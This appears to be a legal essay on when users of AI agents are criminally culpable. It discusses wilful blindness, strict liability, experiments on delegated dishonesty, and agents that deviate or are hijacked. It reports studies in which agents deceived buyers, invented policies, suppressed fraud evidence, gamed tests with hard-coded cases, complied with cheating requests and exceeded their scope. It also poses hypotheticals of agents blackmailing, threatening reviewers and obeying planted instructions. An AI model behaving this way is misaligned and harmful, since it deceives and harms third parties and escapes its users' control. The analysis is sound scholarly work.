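An agent may also leave a log of its reasoning, including a plan to deceive someone. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that such logs can sometimes be read as resembling mens rea. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, argues that the law could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for some purposes without supposing that the agent has a mind. It argues that legal intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, which courts infer from conduct and attribute even to corporations, which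 have no minds either. The paper favors this approach for contracts, so that a company that lets an agent negotiate is bound by the deal. It opposes attributing intent to the machine in criminal law, because blaming or punishing a machine would be meaningless. In criminal cases, it says, the agent's persistence shows only what risks the people who deployed it may have taken.

That restraint seems right. If an agent's log contains a plan to hide a defect from a buyer, the log helps to prove that the buyer was deceived. But it isn't evidence of the user's state of mind unless he read the plan, expected something like it or deliberately avoided seeing it.

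### Suspecting and not looking

The defendant in *United States v. Jewell* (1976) drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug, reasoning that wilful blindness can count as knowledge.

The Supreme Court set out a stricter test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. A company had copied a rival's fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It said these two requirements separate wilful blindness from recklessness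 and negligence.

The second requirement, a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth, is harder to apply to users of AI agents. A manager may have to cut conversations short or send reports back unread to stay ignorant of what a human assistant is doing. A user can stay ignorant of what an agent is doing just by not opening its log. Turning the log off, or telling the agent to leave its methods out of its reports, is a deliberate step, but never looking at the log may not be. The Model Penal Code doesn't require a deliberate step, so a user who strongly suspects fraud and does nothing has knowledge under the Code but perhaps not under *Global-Tech*.

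Gervais and Nay go further. They suggest that if someone uses an agent in a high-risk setting without testing it, even though testing is practicable, a court may infer that they were aware of the danger. This stretches the doctrine, because someone who never thought to test the agent was negligent but wasn't trying to avoid learning of the danger.

Treating wilful blindness as knowledge assumes that the two are equally culpable. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this is only sometimes true. On his account, people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before doing something that may be harmful, and wilful blindness is as culpable as knowledge only when the breach of that duty is serious enough. Consider two doctors who each suspect that an agent is sending false bills. One could check in five minutes but chooses not to, so as to be able to deny knowing later. The other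 puts off checking because she is treating casualties from a train crash. Only the first is about as culpable as someone who knows the bills are false.

### What users can be expected to foresee

The more often agents break the law unasked, the harder it becomes for a user to claim that he never considered the possibility. In *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, Nair (2026) describes a May 2026 study by New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. Agents in commercial simulations misrepresented product defects, invented company policies and coordinated prices, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Nair's article appeared on a news site whose writers seem to be AI systems, and it does not report how often this happened. Nair also writes that the agents were "developing internal intent", but reasoning traces are limited evidence for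 such a strong conclusion.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette about similar behaviour in agents that at first weighed refund requests carefully but came to dismiss most of them, often without review. Refusing a refund is usually a civil matter, but lying to a buyer about a defect can be fraud. Price coordination can also be a crime in the United States, but the offence requires an agreement, and it isn't obvious that two agents can make one that incriminates their users.

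Several other experiments gave agents open-ended commercial goals like those a real user might set. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), most agents told to maximise a company's profit chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave agents businesses to run in a simulation. Many went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. The options for recovering them were often harmful, including dealings on the dark web. The team repeated its experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models.

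Gervais and Nay had pairs of agents negotiate a software licence a hundred times, and found that the agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Human negotiators routinely bluff about their budgets, often lawfully, so this is weaker evidence about crime. In another experiment, an agent had to build a web server while files went missing and settings became corrupted. In fifty trials it never changed its goal, and it succeeded most often when the obstacles were worst, because it then abandoned the failing approach and found a new one. A user who knows this has less excuse for assuming that his agent will stop when the honest route is blocked.

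Simulations designed to tempt an agent are a poor guide to how often agents will misbehave in an ordinary office. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a rate, but it covers the institute's own tests. According to Scientific American, the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The other five models took none. In one sequence, Mythos 5 behaved in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so, though the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

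Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If a user knew that his agent had an 8% chance of committing fraud, the risk could well be substantial enough for recklessness. Recklessness has no fixed threshold and depends partly on whether he had a good reason to take the risk. But 8% is far below the high probability needed for wilful blindness, let alone practical certainty.

A user who runs many agents can be practically certain that at least one will commit a crime, even if he doesn't know which. If each run carried an independent 8% risk of a crime, a user who started fifty would face about a 98% chance of at least one. Courts may hesitate to call that certainty knowledge, since a firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will die, and nobody charges it with knowingly killing him. But the value of a skyscraper can justify some risk, and it would be much harder to justify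 starting fifty agents in the expectation that one will defraud somebody.

Published findings like these bear directly on negligence, but recklessness still depends on what the particular user was aware of, and a florist may never have read the papers that document a risk. For that reason, Gervais and Nay seem to go too far when they argue that evidence about agents leaves less room for plausible denial, and that negligence may come to be reserved for risks nobody has yet documented. Awareness is much easier to infer when the user is a company with its own AI safety staff, or when the provider displayed a warning before the agent started. As such incidents become common knowledge, juries will presumably stop believing users who say they were unaware of the risk. The best evidence will often come from the user's own experience, for example if he heard that the same agent lied to a customer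 last month.

### Objective standards and strict liability

One response is to use objective standards instead of looking for actual intent. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin recommend this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They point out that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people might escape liability by using them. Under objective standards, the law can either ascribe to the program the intention that its behaviour would normally indicate, or hold the people responsible for it to a standard of reasonable behaviour. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

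That last principle supports treating the two kinds of delegation alike, as the comparison test requires, but it gives no reason to punish the AI user more. Objective standards suit civil cases better than serious crimes. When a victim sues for compensation, somebody has to bear the loss, and it makes sense for the careless person to bear it. A fraud conviction, however, publicly labels the defendant dishonest, and a person can be careless without being dishonest.

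Krook would sometimes impose liability without proof of fault. He argues for this partly by counting outcomes for four parties (a user, an agent, a developer and a hired worker) in each of five scenarios. Liability is clear in only one of the twenty outcomes, where the user orders a crime. Ten depend on proof of knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party escapes liability. But five of those nine outcomes concern the agent itself, whose immunity matters little if a human can be held responsible.

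Krook proposes strict liability for users when the danger is common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove any mental state. His model is England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for damage it causes. The user would be the agent's "keeper", and the agent might count as dangerous if it had no safeguards or a known tendency to commit crimes. Krook admits that foreseeability would probably still matter, because a user cannot know that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only at random. The Animals Act also provides for compensation, not imprisonment.

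The classic objection to strict liability in serious crimes comes from *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette found spent bomb casings on a government range, assumed they were abandoned, and sold them for $84. The government argued that its theft statute did not require criminal intent, but the Supreme Court disagreed and reversed his conviction. The Court accepted strict liability for some regulatory offences, such as selling impure food, where penalties are usually small. An offence of running an unsafe agent, punishable by a fine, might belong in that group. A hacking conviction for the shop owner in Case C would not belong there, because he did nothing that deserves the label and could have avoided the conviction only by not using an agent. Supporters can reply that strict liability encourages vigilance, as it does for chemical plants, but plant operators are professionals who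 can be expected to know the hazards of their trade.

Krook's other proposal, an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, at least targets a deliberate choice. Krook worries that it would burden researchers, who sometimes bypass safeguards for legitimate reasons. Limiting the offence to people who bypass safeguards in order to commit a crime would protect researchers, but the law of attempt already covers some of that conduct. Bypassing a safeguard may be more useful as evidence of what the user knew, since someone who has worked around an agent's refusals can hardly claim he hadn't realised what it would do.

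Gervais and Nay prefer endangerment offences, which would punish someone for deploying a poorly controlled agent in a high-risk setting whether or not harm follows. They warn that a broad version could discourage innovation, and they think much of the harm agents cause is better left to civil liability and regulators. But for a reckless user, endangerment seems a better fit than either acquittal or a fraud conviction, because he would be convicted for the risk he chose to take.

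### Whether weaker intent earns a second discount

The law mostly accounts for attenuated intent before sentencing, when the court decides which offence, if any, the user committed. If he lacked the mental state an offence requires, the court must acquit him of it, though he may be guilty of something less serious. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a still lesser offence. A person convicted of manslaughter has already benefited from being merely reckless, and shortening his sentence for the same reason would count it in his favour twice.

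The same applies to a user convicted of a fraud he ordered. The jury has found that he intended to defraud, no matter how many details he left to the agent. If there is serious doubt about what he intended, he should be acquitted rather than given a shorter sentence, which would still punish him for a crime he may not have committed.

A defender of the discount can reply that offences are broad, so people convicted of the same one can differ a good deal in culpability. This is true, and it sometimes justifies a lower sentence. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, for example, the law groups people who only suspected with people who knew. If Sarch is right that some of those who only suspected are less culpable, a judge has good reason to sentence them less severely. A mistake about scale can also justify a lower sentence. Suppose a user expects his agent to cheat a few people out of $5,000,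 and it takes $500,000 before he looks again. Both sums may fall under the same offence, so the conviction does not reflect his mistake about the size of the harm.

Neither reason depends on AI. A person could also ignore suspicions about a human bookkeeper or underestimate a fraud carried out by chain letter. Under the comparison test, a judge should take the user's actual knowledge into account but give no further reduction because an agent was involved.

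The remaining difference is that the user decided once, while the swindler working by hand decided forty times. Repeated decisions may show more determination, and a user who never faced a victim may not have known how he would react. But he also chose a method that meant he never had to find out. Coscia's single decision to commission his programs led to hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders, and he challenged his sentence over the calculation of losses. It would be odd to treat a fraudster who pays a printer to send ten thousand identical letters more leniently than one who writes each letter himself. If anything, a single decision is worse when the person knows how much will follow from it.

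### The clinic manager

The manager in Case B gave a lawful instruction. Clinics maximise reimbursements by, for example, chasing unpaid claims and correcting codes that understate the treatment. At that point she was at most careless in not asking how the agent would do the job.

Her position changes as income per patient rises and the insurer starts asking about codes. Health care fraud must be knowing and wilful, so the outcome depends on what the jury thinks she knew and intended while the agent kept running.

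| What the jury finds | Her mental state | Guilty of health care fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| She never connected the extra income with false bills | Negligence at most | No |
| She saw some risk of false bills and hoped for the best | Recklessness | No, though she may face civil liability |
| She thought the bills were probably false and took steps to avoid finding out | Wilful blindness | Probably, if she also acted wilfully |
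| She knew the bills were false and left the agent running | Knowledge | Yes, for bills sent after she knew |

Ignoring the warning signs could put her in any of the first three rows. How she handled the insurer's queries may be the best evidence of which one applies. If she asked a colleague to look into them and accepted a plausible explanation, she was probably careless or reckless. If she forwarded them to the agent unread and told staff not to compare bills with patients' charts, she looks wilfully blind. Checking ten bills against ten charts might take an afternoon. On Sarch's account, she would therefore need a good excuse for not doing it, and a bonus tied to the clinic's income would make her more culpable.

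Even if she was only reckless, she would not escape all liability. If the clinic billed Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, the civil False Claims Act could apply. It treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge and allows the government to recover three times its losses. In Germany, a court might convict her of fraud if she had foreseen the false bills and accepted them for the sake of a higher income.

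If an American jury did convict her, the judge should exclude from sentencing any bills sent before she knew of the fraud or deliberately avoided knowing. The judge could also be somewhat more lenient for wilful blindness than for knowledge, if her reasons for not checking made her less blameworthy. She should not get a further reduction on the ground that the agent chose the codes, because a manager who suspected a human billing clerk of the same fraud, and avoided the clerk's office for the same reasons, would be just as much to blame.

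## How delegation changes behaviour and blame

A judge who refuses the clinic manager a reduction may still feel that she deserves one, because the agent chose the codes. Jurors, who usually decide guilt in US criminal trials, may feel the same. Economists and psychologists have tested this feeling in experiments, first with human go-betweens and later with machines. If people routinely blame someone too little for acting through something else, a court that trusts its instincts will be too lenient with users of AI agents. Legislatures have a further reason to care, because some people who would never falsify a bill themselves might ask a machine for "more revenue" without much hesitation. Agents would then create new offenders as well as help existing ones.

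### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report the results of ten die rolls. Each roll paid the reported number in cents, so anyone could earn more by lying. This task has been used in hundreds of studies and predicts real misconduct such as fare-dodging. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and the way they could instruct it varied. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model.

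| How the participant reported | What cheating involved | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Telling the machine which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Written instructions | Asking for false reports in ordinary language | About 75% |
| Training examples | Choosing a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
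| A goal | Turning a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Setting a goal lets them leave the lie to the machine, without spelling it out as they would have to in an explicit rule. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it. About half used it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

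The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who turned it at random would have been counted as cheating about 86% of the time, and some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. But the main result also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls and when they relabelled the dial, so it is unlikely to be due only to how they counted cheating.

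For AI agents, the written instructions are more relevant than the dial, because people usually instruct agents in ordinary language. Only about a quarter of these instructions asked for cheating, by the writers' own account, and there was no evidence that people requested more cheating from a machine than from a human. Independent readers saw partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while the writers admitted to it in 10%. The readers may have been too suspicious, but a court interpreting a vague prompt should expect users to describe their own intentions favourably.

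The researchers then repeated the written part with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which, as declared, would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. The evidence that delegation encourages cheating is strong for products that let a user set a goal without specifying the means, and much weaker for delegation in general.

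### Whether the agent obeys

People and machines differed far more in how they responded to dishonest requests. Köbis and colleagues had 975 people act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them for following the instructions as intended. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Warnings helped, but in the die-roll task three of the four models usually responded honestly only when a flat ban on misreporting was added to the end of the user's own prompt, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

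The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, and the closest newer studies appear to measure cheating that nobody asked for. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agents cheated in 64.4% of 2,640 episodes across 44 model versions, nearly always by writing a special case into their code. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) tested seven models and found that two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. In *CheatBench* (2026), adding "Don't cheat!" to the task could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

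These results cannot be used to update the 95% figure, because a model that never cheats unasked might still cheat when told to. They suggest that obedience could vary greatly between models, and a dishonest user can look for one that complies. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see agents' past reports preferred the dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

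A bookkeeper who is asked to send false invoices may refuse, and may call the police. An obedient AI agent removes that safeguard, so more frauds will succeed, which matters to a legislature. But the agent's obedience doesn't make the person who asked any more culpable. If two people type the same request and only one of their agents complies, they are equally culpable, although the law will often punish the completed fraud more than the attempt.

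### People who act through other people

The idea that delegation makes selfishness easier comes from experiments with human agents. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, these principals tended to choose the agents who gave least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for one. That later paper also provides a counterexample, as its title indicates, because delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

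Observers also judge delegators more gently. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Paharia and colleagues described a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version, the company raised the price from $3 a pill to $9. In the other, it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly when it raised the price itself, even though patients paid less, but people who read both versions judged the sale more harshly.

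Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by how much money a player deducted from others as punishment. In each group of four students, one student, the dictator, had 20 points to divide, worth three Swiss francs each. He could give everyone five points, or give himself and a second player nine points each and the other two players one each. He could also let the second player decide. One of the other two players could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

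Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. Those who delegated lost only 1.31 points when the second player chose the unfair split, about 70% less, while the second player lost 3.96. The two players together lost slightly more than five points either way, so most of the blame had moved to the second player. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. The pattern of punishment stayed much the same when another group played ten rounds, so the victims did not learn from experience to see through the tactic.

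In another version, the dictator could delegate the decision to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. This is a better analogy for an AI agent, because no second person could take the blame. If the die chose that split, the dictator lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if he chose it himself. Delegating to a die therefore reduced his punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person.

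Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which delegation could leave the intermediary no choice. A dictator could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take up to $10 from an intermediary, who could then share only what was left. If the dictator took the full $10, the recipient was certain to get nothing. A fourth player still punished the dictator less for this than for keeping the money directly.

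### When the go-between is a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine protects the delegator as much as delegating to a person does. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's pay. For some the agent was another participant, and for others an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participants could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay. After a bad result, people who had relied on a machine fared about 44 euro cents better in these adjustments than people who had relied on themselves. For those who had relied on another person, the advantage was about 10 cents and not statistically significant.

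That is weak evidence about crime. The machine advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and finding an effect in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. Nobody in the experiment had done anything wrong, either, and trusting a competent algorithm that gives an unlucky answer is very different from telling an agent to commit fraud.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case much closer to the legal problem. People in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and took money from them, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated him 87 and the AI 47. When he had asked only for money and the AI had decided to hack, they rated him 50 and the AI 74.

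The high score for ordering the crime is the closest this research comes to the comparison test. A separate group read about a human who hacked the accounts himself after an AI told him to, and he also scored about 87. The stories were not identical, since the human hacker was following a suggestion, but there is no sign here that ordinary people judge a user more leniently for ordering a crime than for committing it himself. If they don't, a jury is unlikely to have much sympathy for the man in Case A.

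The score of 50 for the user who only asked for money is less stable. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell to 28, although he had done and known the same things. His blame also fell when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped safety tests. When the AI had chosen even the goal of getting money, his blame was 49, almost the same as when he had asked for money. These ratings seem to depend on how many other culprits the story includes as well as on what the user did.

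Research with mock jurors suggests what may happen when the law rules out one of those culprits. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans stories about accidental harm, such as an AI system that deleted a business's data. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deletion on the AI and did not want to separately blame the company that ran it. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

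In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company. Many had increased everyone else's share proportionally. After allowing for that, blame still shifted disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments. These were civil cases about carelessness, and criminal juries don't divide guilt by percentage. But the result complicates the fear that users will escape blame by pointing to their agents, because jurors who hear that the agent cannot be guilty may blame the user more.

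Other studies also show no consistent reduction in blame or punishment for people who use a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, found that in a military setting, people blamed a human and a robot working together about as much as two humans. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished them equally. Nguyen and colleagues report that Lima and others found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expect developers to pay more.

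A jury's view of the agent might also affect how it assigns blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who see a human-like mind in an AI blame it more, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found at most a weak link between how much mind people saw in the systems they used themselves and how much fault they gave the AI. A defence lawyer may still find it worthwhile to say that the agent "decided" to commit the fraud.

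### A moral difference or a mistake

All of these experiments differ greatly from a criminal case. A participant in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and nobody risked a criminal record. People who misreport a die roll for a few cents might never send a false invoice. The observers were lay people who did not sit through a trial or apply sentencing law. They resemble jurors more than judges, so the results are more relevant to verdicts than to the length of sentences. None of the studies had participants sentence two convicted offenders who differed only in whether they had used an AI agent.

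With those limits in mind, part of the reduced blame seems justified. The user who asked for money did not ask for a hack, and criminal law would also treat him differently from a user who did. The dictator who used a die took a 40% risk of an unfair result instead of choosing one for certain. His punishment fell by a third, less than the 60% reduction that a calculation based strictly on risk would give. Even the large reduction for using another person makes some sense, because the second player was free to choose fairly and often did.

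Those reasons cannot explain the rest. Coffman's dictator was certain that the recipient would get nothing, and the intermediary could do nothing about it, yet people still punished the dictator less. Describing a program as two components doesn't change what its user intended. Only people who had nothing to compare the sale with thought better of the drug company for selling the rights. Feier and colleagues think the leniency they found reflects a "subtle behavioral tendency" and not ethical reflection, and that seems the best explanation of these cases too.

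A defender of the intuition could fairly object that comparing two cases side by side draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which in the drug example was the price. Comparing cases with equal harm would address this. Blaming the user less is sound as long as the reduction reflects what he knew, what he risked and what he could control, all of which courts already consider directly. If a reduction remains when these are held constant, a court should treat it as an error.

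In Case A, a judge can correct that error by applying the comparison test before passing sentence. The error is more likely in Case B, where jurors may focus on the manager's innocent instruction and divide the blame among her, the agent and the company that built it, when they should ask what she did after the insurer's queries arrived.

### Whether easier temptation changes blame

Köbis and colleagues warn that delegation to machines may cause a surge in unethical behaviour because it lowers moral and practical barriers, "not out of malice". That could be an argument for leniency. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, so the groups should have been much alike, yet 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with only about 15% of those who used the dial. Most of those who cheated with the dial would therefore probably have told the truth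 if they had reported the rolls themselves. Their cheating is weaker evidence of a dishonest character than a lie told in person, and a judge assessing how dangerous an offender is could reasonably take that into account.

The machine only made cheating less uncomfortable, which is not a good reason to think the act itself less blameworthy. A person who feels less discomfort can still see that he is cheating. Temptation mitigates blame most convincingly when doing the right thing is hard, as it is for a man who steals food because his children are hungry. The people setting the dial were under no such pressure, since "maximize accuracy" was as easy to choose as "maximize profit".

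Some would judge a user more harshly for giving in to an easy temptation, either because so little was pushing him or because he chose an agent to avoid facing the lie. If he did want to avoid facing it, that is evidence of intent or of something close to wilful blindness, and the court should count it only once, as such evidence. But it is unsafe to assume that users generally have this motive. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the machine offered deniability, but about half delegated whichever way they had to instruct it. In every game situation in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people handed at least 20% of their decisions to an AI. Delegating could have helped them avoid blame for selfish choices, but it also saved them from writing a justification.

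Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, separated blame from deterrence in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He accepted that a crime committed under strong temptation is weaker evidence of a depraved character, but argued that the punishment must still rise with the temptation if it is to deter. On this view, if an AI agent makes a crime more tempting, the user is about as culpable as before, but the state has more reason to discourage the crime. That seems right, though it is mainly for legislatures to act on, because a judge can't tell from one defendant's case how many other people an agent would tempt.

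Deterrence is a clearer reason to refuse a shorter sentence for people who act through an agent than to impose a longer one. Dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment delegated more than three times as often when delegation could protect them from punishment. If courts took a third off the sentence of anyone who used an agent, some offenders would presumably use one to get the reduction. Feier and colleagues did not find people exploiting machines in this way. In their study, 56% of participants delegated when the delegate was a machine and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could easily be chance. But those participants could not have learned that a machine would protect them, whereas defence lawyers would soon tell their clients about a reduction in sentence.

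Increasing the penalty would help only if potential offenders knew about it and expected to be caught. Changing the software may be simpler. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let users easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. A billing agent could, for example, require the manager to specify which codes it may change and on what evidence. In the die-roll task, about 75% of people were honest when they had to write explicit rules, compared with about 15% when they only had to set a goal. A legislature could require such designs without changing the penalty.

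## When the agent goes beyond its instructions

Better design would prevent some unwanted acts, but agents will still misread orders, take shortcuts nobody suggested and obey instructions that strangers have planted. Such deviations give a user his best argument for reduced blame, because they bear on what he chose and what he could control. The strength of this argument depends on what he asked for, why the agent deviated and what he did when he found out.

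### When the order was already criminal

Suppose the agent in Case A sends the false invoices as instructed. When one firm refuses to pay, the agent blackmails it by threatening to publish its customers' private data, though the man had ordered only the fraud.

Courts have long dealt with human accomplices who commit crimes beyond the one agreed. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that someone who joins in one crime is not guilty of a companion's further crime just because he foresaw it. He must have intended to assist or encourage it, although his foresight can be evidence of that intent. German law similarly limits an instigator's guilt to the offence he intended.

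Italian law has separate rules for crimes committed by a partner and for unintended results. Under article 116 of the Italian Criminal Code, a participant in a crime is liable for a different crime that another participant commits, if it resulted from his own conduct, but his penalty is lower if that crime is more serious than the one he wanted. Article 83 applies when an offender causes a result he did not intend, through a mistake in using his means or for some other reason. He is liable for that result only as negligence, and only if the law punishes causing it negligently. Article 83 seems to fit better, because an AI agent is not a participant. It would also be better for the man, because extortion requires intent.

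If he isn't convicted of the blackmail, a judge still has to decide whether it makes the fraud worse. The blackmail should count to the extent that he foresaw it or knowingly risked it. He will find it harder to claim surprise than a user with a lawful goal would, because an agent told to get money by lying has few honest options when a victim refuses. But if he had told the agent to drop any firm that objected, he deserves some credit for setting that limit.

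### Why the agent strayed

When the order was lawful, the cause of the deviation matters more. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to "get rid of" his bad reviews. He wants it to answer complaints and report fake reviews to the platform, but the agent sends the reviewers threatening messages.

If the order was unclear, a court should ask what the owner understood by it. Any limits he set, such as using only the platform's complaint form, help show this. If the agent asked him what he meant, his answer is also good evidence, and a reply of "whatever works" shows that he accepted the ambiguity. If the agent never asked, he wrote a bad instruction, which is rarely a crime.

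The owner has much less excuse if the agent threatened a reviewer last month and he knew about it. A court should then ask what he changed. Adding an instruction to the prompt shows some care, but *CheatBench* found that telling agents not to cheat did not reliably stop them. Requiring approval before the agent sends messages would show more care. A court should also look at how specific any warning was. A user learns far more from a notice that this agent may contact third parties when it is stuck than from a general statement that AI can make mistakes, which people see so often that they stop reading it.

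Other failures come without warning. An overnight update might cause an agent to start deleting a supplier's files. Nobody could have prevented the first deletion without watching every step, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The supervision a court expects should therefore depend on what the agent can damage. A weekly look at the log may be enough for an agent that reads public web pages, but not for one that can move money.

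A user who was blameless when the agent began causing harm can become guilty by doing nothing once he finds out. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep while smoking and woke to find the mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger, however innocently, and did nothing about it once he realised. Some American courts recognise a similar duty. A user who learns that his agent is deleting files and lets it continue is in a similar position to Miller, though the agent may keep a precise record of when he opened the alert. The court should ask how soon he stopped the agent, whether he was able to, and whether he warned the supplier.

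### Hijacking and Case C

The shop owner in Case C, whose agent followed hostile instructions from a stranger, should be acquitted of the break-in, though slightly different facts could lead to a different verdict.

Suppose he had given the agent all his passwords and let it run any program, though a price checker needs neither, because that was easier than choosing settings. He would have made the break-in easier, and the rival might have a good civil claim for carelessness. The main federal hacking statute would still not apply to him, because it requires intentional access. Its provision on recklessness concerns damage done by someone who intentionally got in.

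Now suppose the limits were in place, but he read the log on Tuesday, saw the rival's supplier prices in it and left the agent running until Friday because they were useful. From Tuesday he knowingly allowed the access. A court could convict him for those three days, since the hijacking would explain only how the crime began. He would be a little less culpable than someone who planned the break-in, because he took advantage of one that someone else had started.

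The stranger who planted the text is no less culpable because he used someone else's agent. If he knew that an innocent shop owner would come under suspicion, a judge could reasonably count that against him.

Hijacking is also easy to claim falsely. In 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager whose computer had attacked the Port of Houston's systems. He said hackers had planted a program on his computer. When investigators found no trace of one, he said it could have deleted itself. A user could make the same claim about an agent, or plant the hostile text himself. At trial the prosecution must disprove such a story beyond reasonable doubt, so a false one may succeed. At sentencing, a US defendant usually has to prove the facts that favour him, and a good log would help an honest defendant do so.

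### Drivers who were not driving

Courts have already judged people who left a car to drive itself. Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, and her job was to watch the road. Federal accident investigators blamed her use of her phone but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

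In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to stay attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, an offence that can carry six years in prison. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

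Neither of them went to prison, but two plea deals are too little evidence that courts are more lenient when a machine is involved, since people who kill through inattention in ordinary cars sometimes get probation too. The cases are better evidence about liability. In both, prosecutors charged the human even though the machine was steering, because supervising it was the human's job.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. If the car runs a red light, this "user-in-charge" is not guilty. He remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and he can lose the immunity if he has enough time to respond to the car's signal to take over but fails to do so. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second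 half of 2027.

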